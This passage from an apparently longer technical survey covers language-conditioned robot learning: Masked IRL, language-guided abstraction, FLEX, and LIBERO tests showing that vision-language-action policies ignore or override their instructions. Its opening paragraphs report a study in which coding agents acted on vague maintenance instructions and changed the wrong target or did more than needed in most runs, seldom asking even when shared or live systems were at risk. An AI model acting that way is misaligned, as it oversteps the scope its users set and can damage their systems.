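Guessing is most dangerous when an agent can change a working system. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting an old branch of code or restarting a service. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it specified the action and its target and how much damage a mistake could do. The correct action was the same in every version. The tests used Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4, so the results may not reflect how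 the strongest current models behave.

When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the model and the software that ran it. A vague target was the main cause. When the instruction named the target exactly, 67.9% of actions were correct and stayed within bounds, compared with 8.6% for the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one". Making the intended action less clear had a smaller effect, reducing that share from 50.9% to 29.4%.

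The damage a mistake could do hardly affected whether the agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it could spread to shared or live systems. By Derner's reasoning about the downsides of asking and acting, they should have been much more willing to ask in the second case.

The agents asked a question in between 1.7% of runs, for DeepSeek-v4, and 44.5%, for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. The software around the model also affected how often it asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex software but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing a plan. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes it easier for the model to ask the user a question.

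## Using language to say which features of a demonstration matter: Masked IRL

DeL-TaCo's policy receives both a demonstration and a sentence, and training determines what it uses from each. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses them for different purposes. The demonstration shows the robot how to act, and the sentence helps it work out which parts of the scene matter. The robot learns a reward function from both, which makes this a form of inverse reinforcement learning.

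Suppose a robot arm has to carry a cup of coffee across a table. A laptop lies in the middle, and a person stands beside the table. The shortest path goes straight over the laptop. The demonstrator instead moves the cup in a curve that bends towards the person:

| | Shortest path | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Closest distance to the laptop | 0 cm | 30 cm |
| Closest distance to the person | 80 cm | 50 cm |
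| Height above the table | 20 cm | 20 cm |

The demonstrator may want the cup to stay away from the laptop or close to the person. The demonstrated path fits both preferences, because many rewards fit any one demonstration.

### Maximum-entropy IRL

Masked IRL builds on a method that Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed for demonstrators who make mistakes. It assumes that people choose a path τ with a probability that grows exponentially with the path's total reward R(τ):

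P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible paths, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to the laptop. Training adjusts the weights until paths drawn from this distribution have the same average features as the demonstrations. Of the many distributions that would match these averages, this one has the highest entropy, so it makes some paths more likely than others only as much as is needed to match them.

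The noisy agent in the corridor example weighed one action at a time, which can give different probabilities from maximum-entropy IRL. Suppose three routes are equally good and two of them begin on the same road. A driver who weighs one turn at a time takes the separate route half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time. Maximum-entropy IRL gives each route a probability of one third.

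Ziebart and colleagues recorded the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, trained the method on a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403. The learned reward predicted routes that shared 78.8% of their distance with the drivers' actual routes, compared with 72.4% for a model that chose the fastest route.

The method doesn't determine which features matter. In the coffee example, if only the closest distance counts, a reward of 1 point per centimetre from the laptop gives the demonstration a 30-point advantage over the shortest path. A penalty of 1 point per centimetre from the person gives it the same advantage.

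### Marking the irrelevant components

In *From Language to Goals*, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) made the reward depend on an instruction as well as the state. They argued that a reward learned this way transfers to new environments better than a policy that follows instructions directly. Their method, LC-RL, is the baseline for Masked IRL. A single network computes r(s | ℓ), the reward for state s given the sentence ℓ, for every preference people express. In Hwang and colleagues' version, a frozen language model turns the sentence into an embedding, and FiLM uses the embedding to rescale and shift the state.

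The state consists of 19 numbers: three for the position of the robot's gripper, nine for its rotation, three for the person's position, three for the laptop's position, and one for the table's height. A network trained on only a few demonstrations can easily learn accidental patterns among so many numbers.

Hwang and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4o the instruction and a description of all 19 components and asked which ones the robot needed to attend to. The answer is a relevance mask m, with a 1 for each relevant component and a 0 for each irrelevant one. For "Stay away from the laptop", an accurate mask marks the positions of the gripper and the laptop as relevant and the other 13 components as irrelevant.

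During training, the program adds random noise to one irrelevant component at a time and checks whether the reward changes. With s⁽ʲ⁾ for the state after a change to component j, the penalty is

Σ (1 − mⱼ) × |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|, summed over all components and states

The full training loss is the maximum-entropy IRL loss plus λ times this penalty. Hwang and colleagues set λ to 10 in simulation and 1 for the real robot.

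Midway through the demonstration, the cup is 0.3 metres from the laptop and 0.5 metres from the person. A reward of 1 point per metre from the laptop gives 0.3, and a reward of minus 1 point per metre from the person gives −0.5. The program then moves the person half a metre farther away. The laptop reward stays at 0.3, but the person reward drops to −1.0. With a λ of 10, that change of 0.5 adds 5 to the loss for the person reward. Training therefore pushes the network towards the laptop reward, although both rewards fit the demonstration equally well.

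The mask doesn't specify whether the cup should be near the laptop or far from it, since "Stay close to the laptop" would have the same mask. The network has to learn the direction of the preference from the demonstration or the words. The mask also leaves the gripper's position available, so the network could still learn to prefer one spot above the table. Ruling this out requires demonstrations with the laptop in different places.

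### Why not delete the components?

A simpler method is to set every component marked irrelevant to zero before the network receives the state. But if GPT-4o wrongly marks the laptop's position as irrelevant, the network can't learn to avoid the laptop, however many demonstrations it gets. With the penalty, the network still receives the position and can learn to use it if this improves the fit to the demonstrations by more than the penalty adds to the loss. Correct masks for other instructions about the laptop can also help.

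In simulation, both methods did better than LC-RL when the masks were perfect. With GPT-4o's masks, deletion did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, but the penalty still did better than LC-RL.

Hwang and colleagues suggest that deletion removed components the network needed, but their separate test of the masks only partly supports this. In that test, precision is the share of components GPT-4o marked as relevant that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant components that it found.

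| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 78.9% | 100% |
| Ambiguous | 53.1% | 91.0% |
| Ambiguous, then clarified | 70.5% | 88.2% |

With clear instructions, GPT-4o kept some components it should have dropped, but it never dropped one that mattered. This test apparently covered only simple preferences about a single object, so the explanation holds only if GPT-4o makes more serious mistakes when a preference combines several features.

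### Completing "Stay away"

If the person says only "Stay away", GPT-4o can't tell which object to keep in the mask, so Masked IRL adds a step before the mask. GPT-5 receives the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and has to complete the instruction so that it explains the difference between the paths.

The idea comes from ALGAE, a system for finding features missing from a robot's reward, which Peng, Li and colleagues introduced in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024). ALGAE shows a language model the demonstration and the best path under the current reward, then prompts it to name the feature that would explain the difference. It adds that feature, relearns the reward and repeats the comparison.

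In the coffee example, compared with the shortest path, the demonstration is farther from the laptop, nearer to the person and at the same height above the table. Only the laptop fits "Stay away", so GPT-5 should return "Stay away from the laptop". GPT-4o then makes the mask from the completed sentence. If the instruction had been "Stay close" with the same demonstration, the completed sentence would be "Stay close to the person".

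The two channels are complementary here. Assume that the person cares about just one of the three objects and wants the cup either close to it or away from it, with all six possibilities equally likely:

| What the person gives | Preferences that still fit | Bits left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All six | 2.6 |
| "Stay away" | Away from the laptop, person or table | 1.6 |
| The demonstration | Away from the laptop; close to the person | 1 |
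| Both | Away from the laptop | 0 |

The comparison works only if the preference changes the path. If the laptop were at the far end of the table, the shortest path would already avoid it, and the demonstration might look the same as that path. When a path moves away from two objects, GPT-5 can return two instructions, and the reward network trains on both. This gives the network more examples, but one of the instructions may be wrong.

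### Results in simulation and on a real arm

The simulated preferences used five features: the distances to the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the angle of the mug. For each feature, a simulated user could prefer a higher value, prefer a lower value or not care. That makes 3⁵ = 243 combinations, or 242 without the one in which the user cares about none of the features. The researchers trained the reward network on 40 of these preferences, then briefly trained it further on 30 new ones.

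The evaluation measured how often the learned reward ranked the better of two paths higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Masked IRL beat LC-RL by up to 15%. To match it, LC-RL needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations, and deletion needed up to 33% more.

A listener who understands a clear instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" already knows which of the 242 preferences is meant, so the demonstrations were redundant by the definition used here, as in DeL-TaCo's main test. The saving in data therefore shows that masks make instructions easier to ground, but not that they resolve ambiguity.

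The test with ambiguous instructions addresses that question more directly. It covered six preferences: staying close to or away from the table, laptop or person. Each instruction left out either the object ("Stay away") or the relation ("Table"). GPT-5 completed the instructions correctly 76.4% of the time. Random guessing would be right a third of the time when the object is missing and half the time when the relation is missing, or about 42% overall.

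On preferences not used in training, Masked IRL with completed instructions had a win rate 21.4% higher than LC-RL with the ambiguous ones. Completion also helped LC-RL and deletion. Two details make this result look better than a user should expect:

- GPT-5 completed the instructions five times, and the researchers trained on the most accurate set. A user at home wouldn't know which set that was.
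- In the test, the models trained on completed instructions also received completed instructions, while the others received only "Stay away" or "Table". The second group had less information. In practice, the robot needs a demonstration to complete an instruction, so someone who just says "Stay away" gets no help from this step.

Completing the instructions raised the precision of the masks but slightly lowered their recall. GPT-4o tends to keep several objects when the instruction is vague, but if GPT-5 completes the instruction with the wrong object, GPT-4o is likely to drop the right one.

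For the real robot, two experts guided the arm by hand to record 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. The test was to pick the best path from a set of recordings using the learned reward. With masks from GPT-4o, Masked IRL's regret, the gap in true reward between the chosen path and the best one, was 44.8% lower than LC-RL's, and with perfect masks it was 59.4% lower. The demonstrators were experts following assigned preferences, so the results don't show how well the method would work with ordinary users.

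### The forerunner: language-guided abstraction

The earlier paper *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) introduced language-guided abstraction (LGA), which uses language models to choose features for imitation learning, without a reward. A program lists the objects in the camera image, GPT-4 selects those relevant to the task, and the program blanks out the rest. The policy learns from the remaining image and never receives the sentence describing the task. If the task is to bring a fruit, for example, the policy may receive only the outline of an orange.

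In simulated tasks, LGA needed fewer demonstrations than ordinary behavioural cloning. Its policies did about as well as those trained on features that 18 participants had picked by hand, and LGA took much less of people's time. LGA deletes objects, as the simpler version of masking does. But a variant that gave the policy both the masked and the original image also handled new colours and extra objects better than behavioural cloning did, so the benefit didn't depend on deleting information.

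The researchers also tried LGA on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, using one demonstration for each of two tasks. Spot completed both tasks consistently, and most of its failures occurred because the program that names objects described an object badly.

### Correcting the features: FLEX

A mask can only remove features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that changes a robot's list of features whenever a person corrects it in words. A language model, GPT-4o in the experiments, carries out three operations in a fixed order:

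1. **Add** a feature that the correction requires and the list lacks.
2. **Generalise** features that are too narrow, for example from "distance to the laptop" to "distance to electronic devices".
3. **Mask** features that don't matter.

The robot then learns from demonstrations how much to weight each remaining feature. The second operation draws on *GIFT* (2026), which uses a language model to infer the intent behind demonstrations and apply a learned reward to new objects.

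The first test used a small grid world with the correction "Don't burn yourself on the stove". Depending on the scenario, the robot lacked a feature for the stove, had one that didn't extend to other hot objects, or had a useless one for the fridge. The table gives the average reward, where 1 is the best possible path and 0 the worst. "Mask only" starts from a long list of features and removes some, while "one prompt" has the language model generate a whole new list at once.

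| Edits needed | FLEX | Add only (ALGAE) | Mask only | One prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalise | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add, generalise | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add, mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Generalise, mask | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

These scores don't show all of the language model's mistakes. In 105 separate trials of each operation, it made the wrong edit 8.6% of the time when adding, 5.7% when generalising and 3.8% when masking. If these errors are independent, it gets all three right about 83% of the time. Some wrong edits evidently do no harm in a small grid, but they could matter later when the objects change.

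A longer test on a simulated arm carrying coffee shows how this can happen. The user wants to protect all electronic devices and gives one correction in each of five scenes:

| Scene | Correction | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Only a bowl | "Go near the bowl" (a mistake by the user) | Add the bowl |
| A laptop appears | "Don't spill on my laptop" | Add the laptop |
| The bowl overlaps the laptop | "Wait, ignore the bowl now" | Mask the bowl |
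| A phone overlaps the laptop | "Good, don't spill on my laptop" | None |
| Only the phone remains | "Don't spill on my phone too" | Generalise to electronic devices |

In the fourth scene, the robot avoids the phone only because the phone is next to the laptop. The user can't notice this until the laptop is gone, just as the CoinRun agent looked competent while the coin was at the end of the level. Across this and two similar sequences, FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept it, while the other methods did worse as corrections accumulated.

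Twelve people also typed their own corrections. They rated FLEX above both ALGAE and the mask-only method for understanding what they wanted. Differences in ease of use were not statistically significant.

### When the language model's common sense is wrong

All these systems rely on a language model to judge what people usually care about. Participants in FLEX's user study had to teach preferences that the researchers had chosen, such as keeping coffee away from electronics or a lit candle away from paper. A language model can guess these easily, but the FLEX paper acknowledges that this kind of common sense "breaks down" for personal or counterintuitive preferences.

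Suppose someone wants the robot to keep coffee away from an old wooden bowl because it belonged to a grandparent. They say "Be careful with the coffee" and demonstrate a path around both the bowl and a laptop next to it. The language model will probably keep the laptop and mask the bowl, so the robot will avoid the bowl only while the laptop is next to it.

If a program wrongly deletes a feature, later demonstrations can't correct the mistake, as Bayes' rule shows. Suppose the language model rates the laptop as 99 times as likely as the bowl to be the reason. If later demonstrations, with the two objects apart, are each three times as likely under the bowl preference, five of them multiply the odds in the bowl's favor by 3⁵ = 243 and make it the better explanation. But if the program has deleted the bowl, the bowl's probability is zero and no demonstration can raise it. Masked IRL's penalty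 is closer to assigning a low probability than to deleting the feature, but the network still has to overcome a wrong mask during training.

LGA has this problem even with ordinary preferences. Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) give the example of "Throw away the can" in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*. LGA ignores a drill or laptop on the floor because the instruction doesn't mention it, although the user wants the robot to walk around electronics. Their system, PLGA, looks for pairs of demonstrations that differ in ways the instruction doesn't explain. If a person walks over a shirt but around a drill, GPT-4 suggests possible reasons and gives each a probability. When the entropy of these probabilities is high, the robot asks the person.

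A Spot robot trained this way avoided a laptop after demonstrations that included a drill but no laptop. In a study with 12 people, asking them about personal preferences, such as a favourite food, led to better policies than letting GPT-4 guess. But PLGA queries the person only when GPT-4 is uncertain. If GPT-4 confidently predicts that the person avoids electronics, but they actually avoid anything borrowed from a neighbour, PLGA won't query them.

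A robot can also use variation between demonstrations to decide what to ask. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from the observation that people keep a feature steady when they are paying attention to it. If the distance to the laptop varies a lot, the person may not care about it, or may have been too busy keeping the cup upright. The robot can't tell which, so it says it is uncertain about the laptop and asks for more demonstrations.

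In a study with 12 people, demonstrations given after such an explanation improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, while extra demonstrations without an explanation lowered it by 0.018. The effect is small, and the participants already knew all the goals. When the scene contains extra objects, the system first uses a language model to pick out the features a typical person would consider necessary, so it would probably exclude the wooden bowl before it could ask about it.

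A robot can avoid this reliance on common sense by learning the mask from demonstrations alone, as Parekh, Culbertson and Losey (2026) do in *TransMASK*. If a feature varies and the demonstrator's actions don't change with it, training pushes the robot to ignore that feature. The robot is then as likely to learn an unusual preference as a common one. But the demonstrations must vary enough to separate the features. If the bowl is always next to the laptop, the robot can't tell which of the two the person wants to protect.

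## When a robot ignores one of its two channels: tests on the LIBERO benchmark

An instruction and a scene may always appear together in training, like the bowl and the laptop. If a table with a bottle on it always comes with the sentence "Pick up the bottle", a policy can learn to pick up the bottle from the camera image alone and ignore the sentence. The person doesn't choose the camera image to specify the task, so it isn't a channel in the sense used here, but the policy can use it as one, which makes the instruction redundant.

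### Four suites of ten tasks

LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Its designers wanted to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next, but researchers now mostly use it to compare VLAs. They train a policy on LIBERO's demonstrations and test it in very similar scenes. The usual test has four suites of ten tasks each:

| Suite | How the ten tasks differ | What identifies the task |
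|---|---|---|
| Goal | Different things to do in one scene, such as turning on the stove or putting a bowl on it | Only the instruction |
| Object | A different object to move, with its own set of other objects around it | The arrangement of objects |
| Spatial | The same goal, with objects starting in different places | The starting positions |
| Long | Longer tasks, each in its own scene | The scene |

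Ten equally likely tasks amount to log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of uncertainty. If the scene leaves 3.3 bits of uncertainty in the Goal suite and none in the other three, the average across the four suites is 0.83 bits, close to the 0.880 bits that *RoboFollow* gives for LIBERO.

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how much a policy needs the instruction in each suite. They trained one VLA on all four suites as usual and another without instructions. The table shows the success rates.

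| Training | Goal | Object | Spatial | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With instructions | 97.4% | 98.8% | 97.8% | 92.0% | 96.5% |
| Without instructions | 9.8% | 99.6% | 90.2% | 86.0% | 71.4% |

A policy that always did the same one of Goal's ten tasks without failing would succeed 10% of the time, so 9.8% is what we should expect from a robot that moves well but doesn't know which task the person wants. In the other suites, never receiving an instruction lowered the robot's success rate by at most 7.6 points. The gap was also small on RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, where the policy succeeded 44.7% of the time without instructions and 47.8% with them.

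### Why a predictable sentence teaches nothing

In behavioural cloning, the lowest average loss a policy can reach from the image v alone is the entropy H(a | v), the uncertainty about the action a once the image is known. With the sentence l as well, the lowest loss is H(a | v, l). The difference is the most that training can gain from the sentence, and it equals the conditional mutual information between the sentence and the action:

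I(l; a | v) = H(a | v) − H(a | v, l)

Mutual information is symmetric, so the same quantity is also the amount that the action reveals about the sentence:

I(l; a | v) = H(l | v) − H(l | a, v) ≤ H(l | v)

The inequality holds because H(l | a, v) can't be negative. H(l | v) is the uncertainty about the sentence given only the scene. In Object this is about zero, so a policy that uses the sentence can't fit the demonstrations any better than one that ignores it. In Goal the sentence can give up to 3.3 bits of information about the action. If 95% of the demonstrations in a scene are of one task and 5% are of another, the maximum is 0.29 bits.

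Even in Goal, the instruction matters more at some points in an attempt than at others. Once the gripper is above the stove, for example, the image shows much of what the person asked for. In *When Does Language Matter?*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2026) gave two VLAs the same instructions in English and nine other languages. The models' internal states differed from those for the English versions mainly at a few steps of each task.

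The bound shows that training on such data doesn't favour a policy that uses the sentence, but it doesn't rule one out either. Policies that use the sentence and policies that ignore it fit the data equally well, just as "reach the coin" and "go to the end of the level" did in CoinRun. Lian and colleagues' conclusion, that the model can't learn any connection between the sentence and the action beyond what the image already conveys, is therefore too strong.

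Tests that remove the instruction from a trained policy show both outcomes. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, ran this test on OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5, and Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, ran it on several policies, including X-VLA.

| Policy, tested without instructions | Goal | Object | Spatial | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
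| OpenVLA-OFT | 10.0% | 98.2% | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| π0 | 3.4% | 26.8% | 28.0% | 15.6% |
| π0.5 | 10.2% | 56.6% | 68.2% | 71.6% |
| X-VLA | 10.0% | 60.0% | 48.0% | 28.0% |

Every policy did worst on Goal, as the bound suggests. But results on Object range from 98.2% to 26.8%, and a smaller model, SmolVLA, failed all 500 attempts there in Grant and colleagues' test. The low-scoring policies had come to depend on a sentence that added no information about the task. An empty instruction is also unlike anything in their training, so some may have failed because the input was unfamiliar rather than because they lacked information. The rates also depend on the model version and test setup. Grant and colleagues measured 31.6% for π0.5 on Object, while Fang and colleagues measured 56.6%.

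### Giving the robot another task's instruction

An experimenter can test whether a policy follows the scene or the instruction by making the two conflict, which psychologists call a cue-conflict test. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, set up the scene for one task, gave the robot the instruction for another task that was possible in the same scene, and recorded which task it completed first. The instructions came from LIBERO's own tasks, so the policy had seen them in training.

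In Goal, OpenVLA-OFT completed the instructed task 97% of the time. In Object, it completed the instructed task at most 1% of the time and the scene's usual task 97% to 100% of the time, even though the object named in the instruction was in view.

These results came from separate versions of the policy, each trained on one suite, so Xie and Alanwar also tested a single version trained on all four. It followed the swapped instruction 98% of the time in Goal and 0% in Object. The network could evidently use instructions to choose between tasks, but it did so only in the kind of scene where training had required it.

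π0.5 also followed swapped instructions 97% of the time in Goal. In Object, however, it completed the instructed task 28% of the time, the scene's usual task 30% of the time, and neither in the remaining 42%. Xie and Alanwar attribute the difference from OpenVLA-OFT to the way the two models were trained. Their architectures also differ, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

They then made the instructions progressively less readable. In Goal, OpenVLA-OFT still completed the instructed task 74% of the time when the instruction contained only its content words, and 67% when 30% of its words were missing. With random letters or no words, the rate fell to 10–13%. The robot then did the same default task each time, either turning on the stove or putting the bowl on it, and succeeded only when that was the instructed task. In Object, random letters made no difference, and the robot completed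 the usual task in at least 97% of attempts.

Fang and colleagues used a harder test, LIBERO-CF, with 50 new instructions for familiar scenes. Some asked for objects that had only been part of the background in training. π0.5 completed the new task in 13.2% of attempts and the scene's old task in 60.9%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the rates were 0.4% and 78.6%.

A policy might fail at a new task because it can't do the movement, so Fang and colleagues repeated one group of tests without the old task's target object. The average success rate of three policies rose from 20.0% to 40.0%. The policies had therefore failed many of the original tests because the old object was present, even though they could do the new task.

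### A coloured square that made no difference

These results fit the bound, but Goal and Object also differ in other ways. Xie and Alanwar tried to test the cause directly by making the instructions in Goal redundant. They added a small coloured square to the corner of every image, with a different colour for each of the ten tasks, and trained a version of OpenVLA on these images. The square identified the task perfectly, so H(l | v) was zero throughout training.

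When the square and the instruction conflicted, this policy followed the instruction 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, it completed the square's task in only 7% to 8% of attempts, hardly more than the other policy's 3% to 6%. Predictability alone therefore doesn't determine what a policy uses. If it did, this policy should have followed the square and ignored conflicting instructions.

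The bound explains this result if we apply it in reverse, because the square and the sentence each made the other redundant. OpenVLA could already process language before this training, and Xie and Alanwar argue that it fitted the demonstrations through the words, which left nothing for the square to improve. In Object, the arrangement of objects had the advantage because the vision encoder already represented it. Xie and Alanwar compare this to the Stroop effect, in which the word "red" printed in green slows fluent readers when they name the ink colour, but not children who can't read yet.

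Another possibility is that the policy couldn't easily learn to use the square. The square covered only 1/64 of one camera image, and training lasted about 15,000 steps. Training a policy with the square but no instructions would help distinguish these explanations.

### Told not to do the task

An instruction can conflict with the scene without naming another task. Grant and colleagues gave π0.5 instructions that began with "do not", followed by the task. It completed the task in 29 of 30 attempts, compared with 26 of 30 when they told it to do the task. A difference of three attempts is too small to show that the negated instruction improved performance.

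The instruction did reach the network. Grant and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal states as input, to recognise which kind of prompt the model had received. The probe was right more than 99% of the time in the later layers of every language model-based policy they tested. In four of five policies, they could also make the robot pursue the right goal without an instruction by editing the internal states where the instruction would normally be. So the policies had a route from instruction to action, but the scene usually determined what the robot did.

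The probe could have detected negated prompts from the word "not" alone, so it doesn't show that π0.5 represented the task as forbidden. Robot demonstrations show people doing what an instruction describes, so a policy has little chance to learn from them how "not" should change its behaviour. "Do not turn on the stove" contains all the content words of "Turn on the stove", so a policy that relies on those words will turn on the stove.

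### Making the policy use the words

Lian and colleagues' remedy, LangForce, changes the training objective. It rewards the policy for actions that become more likely once it has read the sentence. By Bayes' rule, this is the same as rewarding actions that help an observer guess the sentence:

log π(a | v, l) − log p(a | v) = log p(l | a, v) − log p(l | v)

In Goal, the observer starts with ten equally likely sentences. If the robot reaches for the stove's knob and this raises the probability of "Turn on the stove" from 0.1 to 0.9, the score is log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits. In Object, the sentence is already certain before the robot moves, so no action can score above zero. The average score over the training data is again the conditional mutual information, so the same bound applies, and LangForce can only make better use of ambiguous cases already in the data.

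To put this into practice, the researchers add 64 learned tokens to the model's input. The network that generates the actions receives only the model's internal states for these tokens. The model can use only what comes before each token, so the order of the input controls what information the tokens contain:

1. In one branch, the order is image, tokens, sentence. The tokens can draw only on the image, and the model learns which actions are likely in the scene.
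2. In the other branch, the order is image, sentence, tokens. The tokens can draw on both, and the model learns the actual policy.
3. An extra term in the loss rewards the tokens in the first branch for helping the model predict the sentence.
4. After training, the robot uses only the second branch, so the method doesn't slow it down.

The third step doesn't quite match the derivation. The tokens in the first branch come from the image alone, so they can't contain any information about the sentence that isn't already in the image. Better results would show that the training helps, but not that it helps for the reason given.

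The main test used SimplerEnv, a simulator in which policies trained on recordings of real robots try similar tasks. LangForce raised the average success rate on four tasks from 55.2% to 66.5%. The added tokens alone raised it to 57.5%, so most of the gain came from the new objective. These recordings probably contained some ambiguity for the method to use, because a policy trained on them without instructions had a loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 with instructions. The first loss is more than 60% higher, although Lian and colleagues call the two comparable.

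A higher success rate doesn't by itself show that a robot follows instructions better. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports*, a survey of language in robots and other embodied agents, that better perception or motor control could also explain the gain. A test on a real arm is more informative because there were several coloured blocks on the table and the instruction determined which one to pick up. When the colour was absent from training, LangForce succeeded in 9 of 30 attempts, compared with 2 for the same model without it. But π0.5 succeeded in 7, so the test gives no clear evidence that LangForce is better than other current policies.

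The paper also reports that the sentences in Goal are harder to predict from the image for LangForce than for the baseline, at 9.47 nats per token compared with 8.51 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Lian and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the policy preserves its uncertainty about the task. But ten equally likely sentences have an entropy of only 2.3 nats for the whole sentence. Both figures are far higher than that, so they mainly show how badly the two models predict the wording.

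Fang and colleagues strengthen the effect of the instruction after training. Their method calculates one action with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerates the difference:

a = a_without + ω (a_with − a_without)

Suppose the robot would move its gripper 2 centimetres to the left without an instruction and 1 centimetre to the left with one. The instruction shifts the movement 1 centimetre to the right. With ω = 1.5, the gripper moves half a centimetre to the left, and with ω = 3 it moves 1 centimetre to the right.

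On LIBERO-CF, this raised π0.5's success rate from 13.2% to 16.8%, or to 21.7% when a separately trained policy supplied the action without the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate rose only from 0.4% to 2.1%, even with the separate policy and a larger ω. If a policy barely responds to the instruction, its actions with and without the instruction differ too little for exaggerating the difference to help much. Too large an ω also makes the movements less accurate.

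### One or two demonstrations of the other task

The most direct remedy is to change the data. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on a real robot. For each scene, they used 20 demonstrations of one task and zero, one or two demonstrations of each of two other tasks. They tested the robot ten times on each of four of these other tasks: picking up the left cup or the right cup instead of the middle one, and putting a cup on a plate or in a basket instead of stacking it. The table's second column gives H(l | v), calculated from the share of demonstrations for each task.

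| Demonstrations of each other task | Uncertainty about the instruction | π0.5 | π0.5 with the difference exaggerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 0.53 bits | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 0.82 bits | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Two demonstrations of each task greatly increased π0.5's successes, but they also taught the robot how to do the tasks. Successes rose from 0 to 6 in 20 attempts for the left and right cups, and from 3 to 16 for the plate and the basket. The smaller gain is better evidence that the robot learned to use the instruction, because picking up the left or right cup takes almost the same movement as picking up the middle one.

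Leaving out the instruction in some training examples had the opposite effect, reducing π0.5's success on one group of LIBERO-CF tasks from 24.4% to 3.7%. This makes sense because such examples train the policy to act without an instruction.

A second channel is therefore useful only if the training data include cases where only that channel identifies the task. These cases also have to occur in the scenes where the channel will be needed. The policy trained on all four suites saw ten tasks in Goal that depended on the instruction, but it still did not follow instructions in Object. DeL-TaCo's training included cases where only the sentence identified the task, because a demonstration with a red container on the left could be paired with a sentence about either "red" or "left".

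Lian and colleagues recommend that people who collect robot data prioritize scenes where several tasks are possible. They add that replacing existing datasets would be expensive, and that a policy could still find shortcuts in more varied data. *CounterAlign* (2026) instead adds counterfactual supervision to the training of π0.5. It tests the result on LIBERO-PRO, a version of the benchmark that changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction or the task itself.

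### Is it harmless to ignore a redundant instruction?

On the ordinary LIBERO test, where the instruction and the scene don't conflict, a robot loses nothing by ignoring a redundant instruction. Lian and colleagues' policy did slightly better on the Object suite without instructions. Ignoring them can also be an advantage. When Xie and Alanwar made the instructions unreadable, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded at least 97% of the time on Object, while π0.5's success rate fell to between 62% and 72%. A robot that receives garbled instructions in a noisy kitchen might do better if it relied on the scene.

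The ordinary test can't show whether the robot understands its instructions. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, OpenVLA-OFT with Spanish instructions succeeded 97.8% of the time on Object, almost the same as in English, but only 11.2% of the time on Goal. Someone who tested only Object would wrongly conclude that the robot understood Spanish.

Conflicts also matter more than their frequency suggests. If a person wants the usual task 95% of the time, a robot that ignores instructions will be right 95% of the time. But it will be wrong every time the person wants something else, such as the usual task in reverse or an object left alone, and those are the times when the person most needs it to follow instructions.

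Following the scene isn't the best policy even if the scene is usually right. Suppose the usual task has a prior probability of 95%, and the robot hears the wrong one of two instructions once in a hundred times. When it hears the instruction for the unusual task, the odds in favour of that task are

(0.05 × 0.99) / (0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 5.2

The robot should therefore believe the instruction, which has about an 84% probability of being correct. If a mistake would be serious, the robot could ask first. But in the Object demonstrations, the usual task has a probability of 100%. A learner that takes that figure literally will treat every conflicting instruction as a mistake, however clearly the person speaks.

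## Language, subgoal images and performance labels in one prompt: π0.7

The LIBERO policies could ignore an instruction because each scene was paired with only one. The opposite problem arises when one instruction is paired with many different recordings. If some people fold a shirt neatly and others fold it badly, and every recording is labeled "Fold the shirt", a policy can't tell from the image and the instruction which kind of fold to learn.

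π0.7 addresses this by adding to the prompt. It is a VLA with about 5 billion parameters from Physical Intelligence, the company that developed π0 and π0.5. Its prompt can include text, pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later, and labels for how fast and how well the robot should work. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, trained it on good and bad demonstrations, failed attempts, recordings of earlier models at work, videos of people and material from the web.

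### What each part settles

The table shows a prompt for peeling vegetables.

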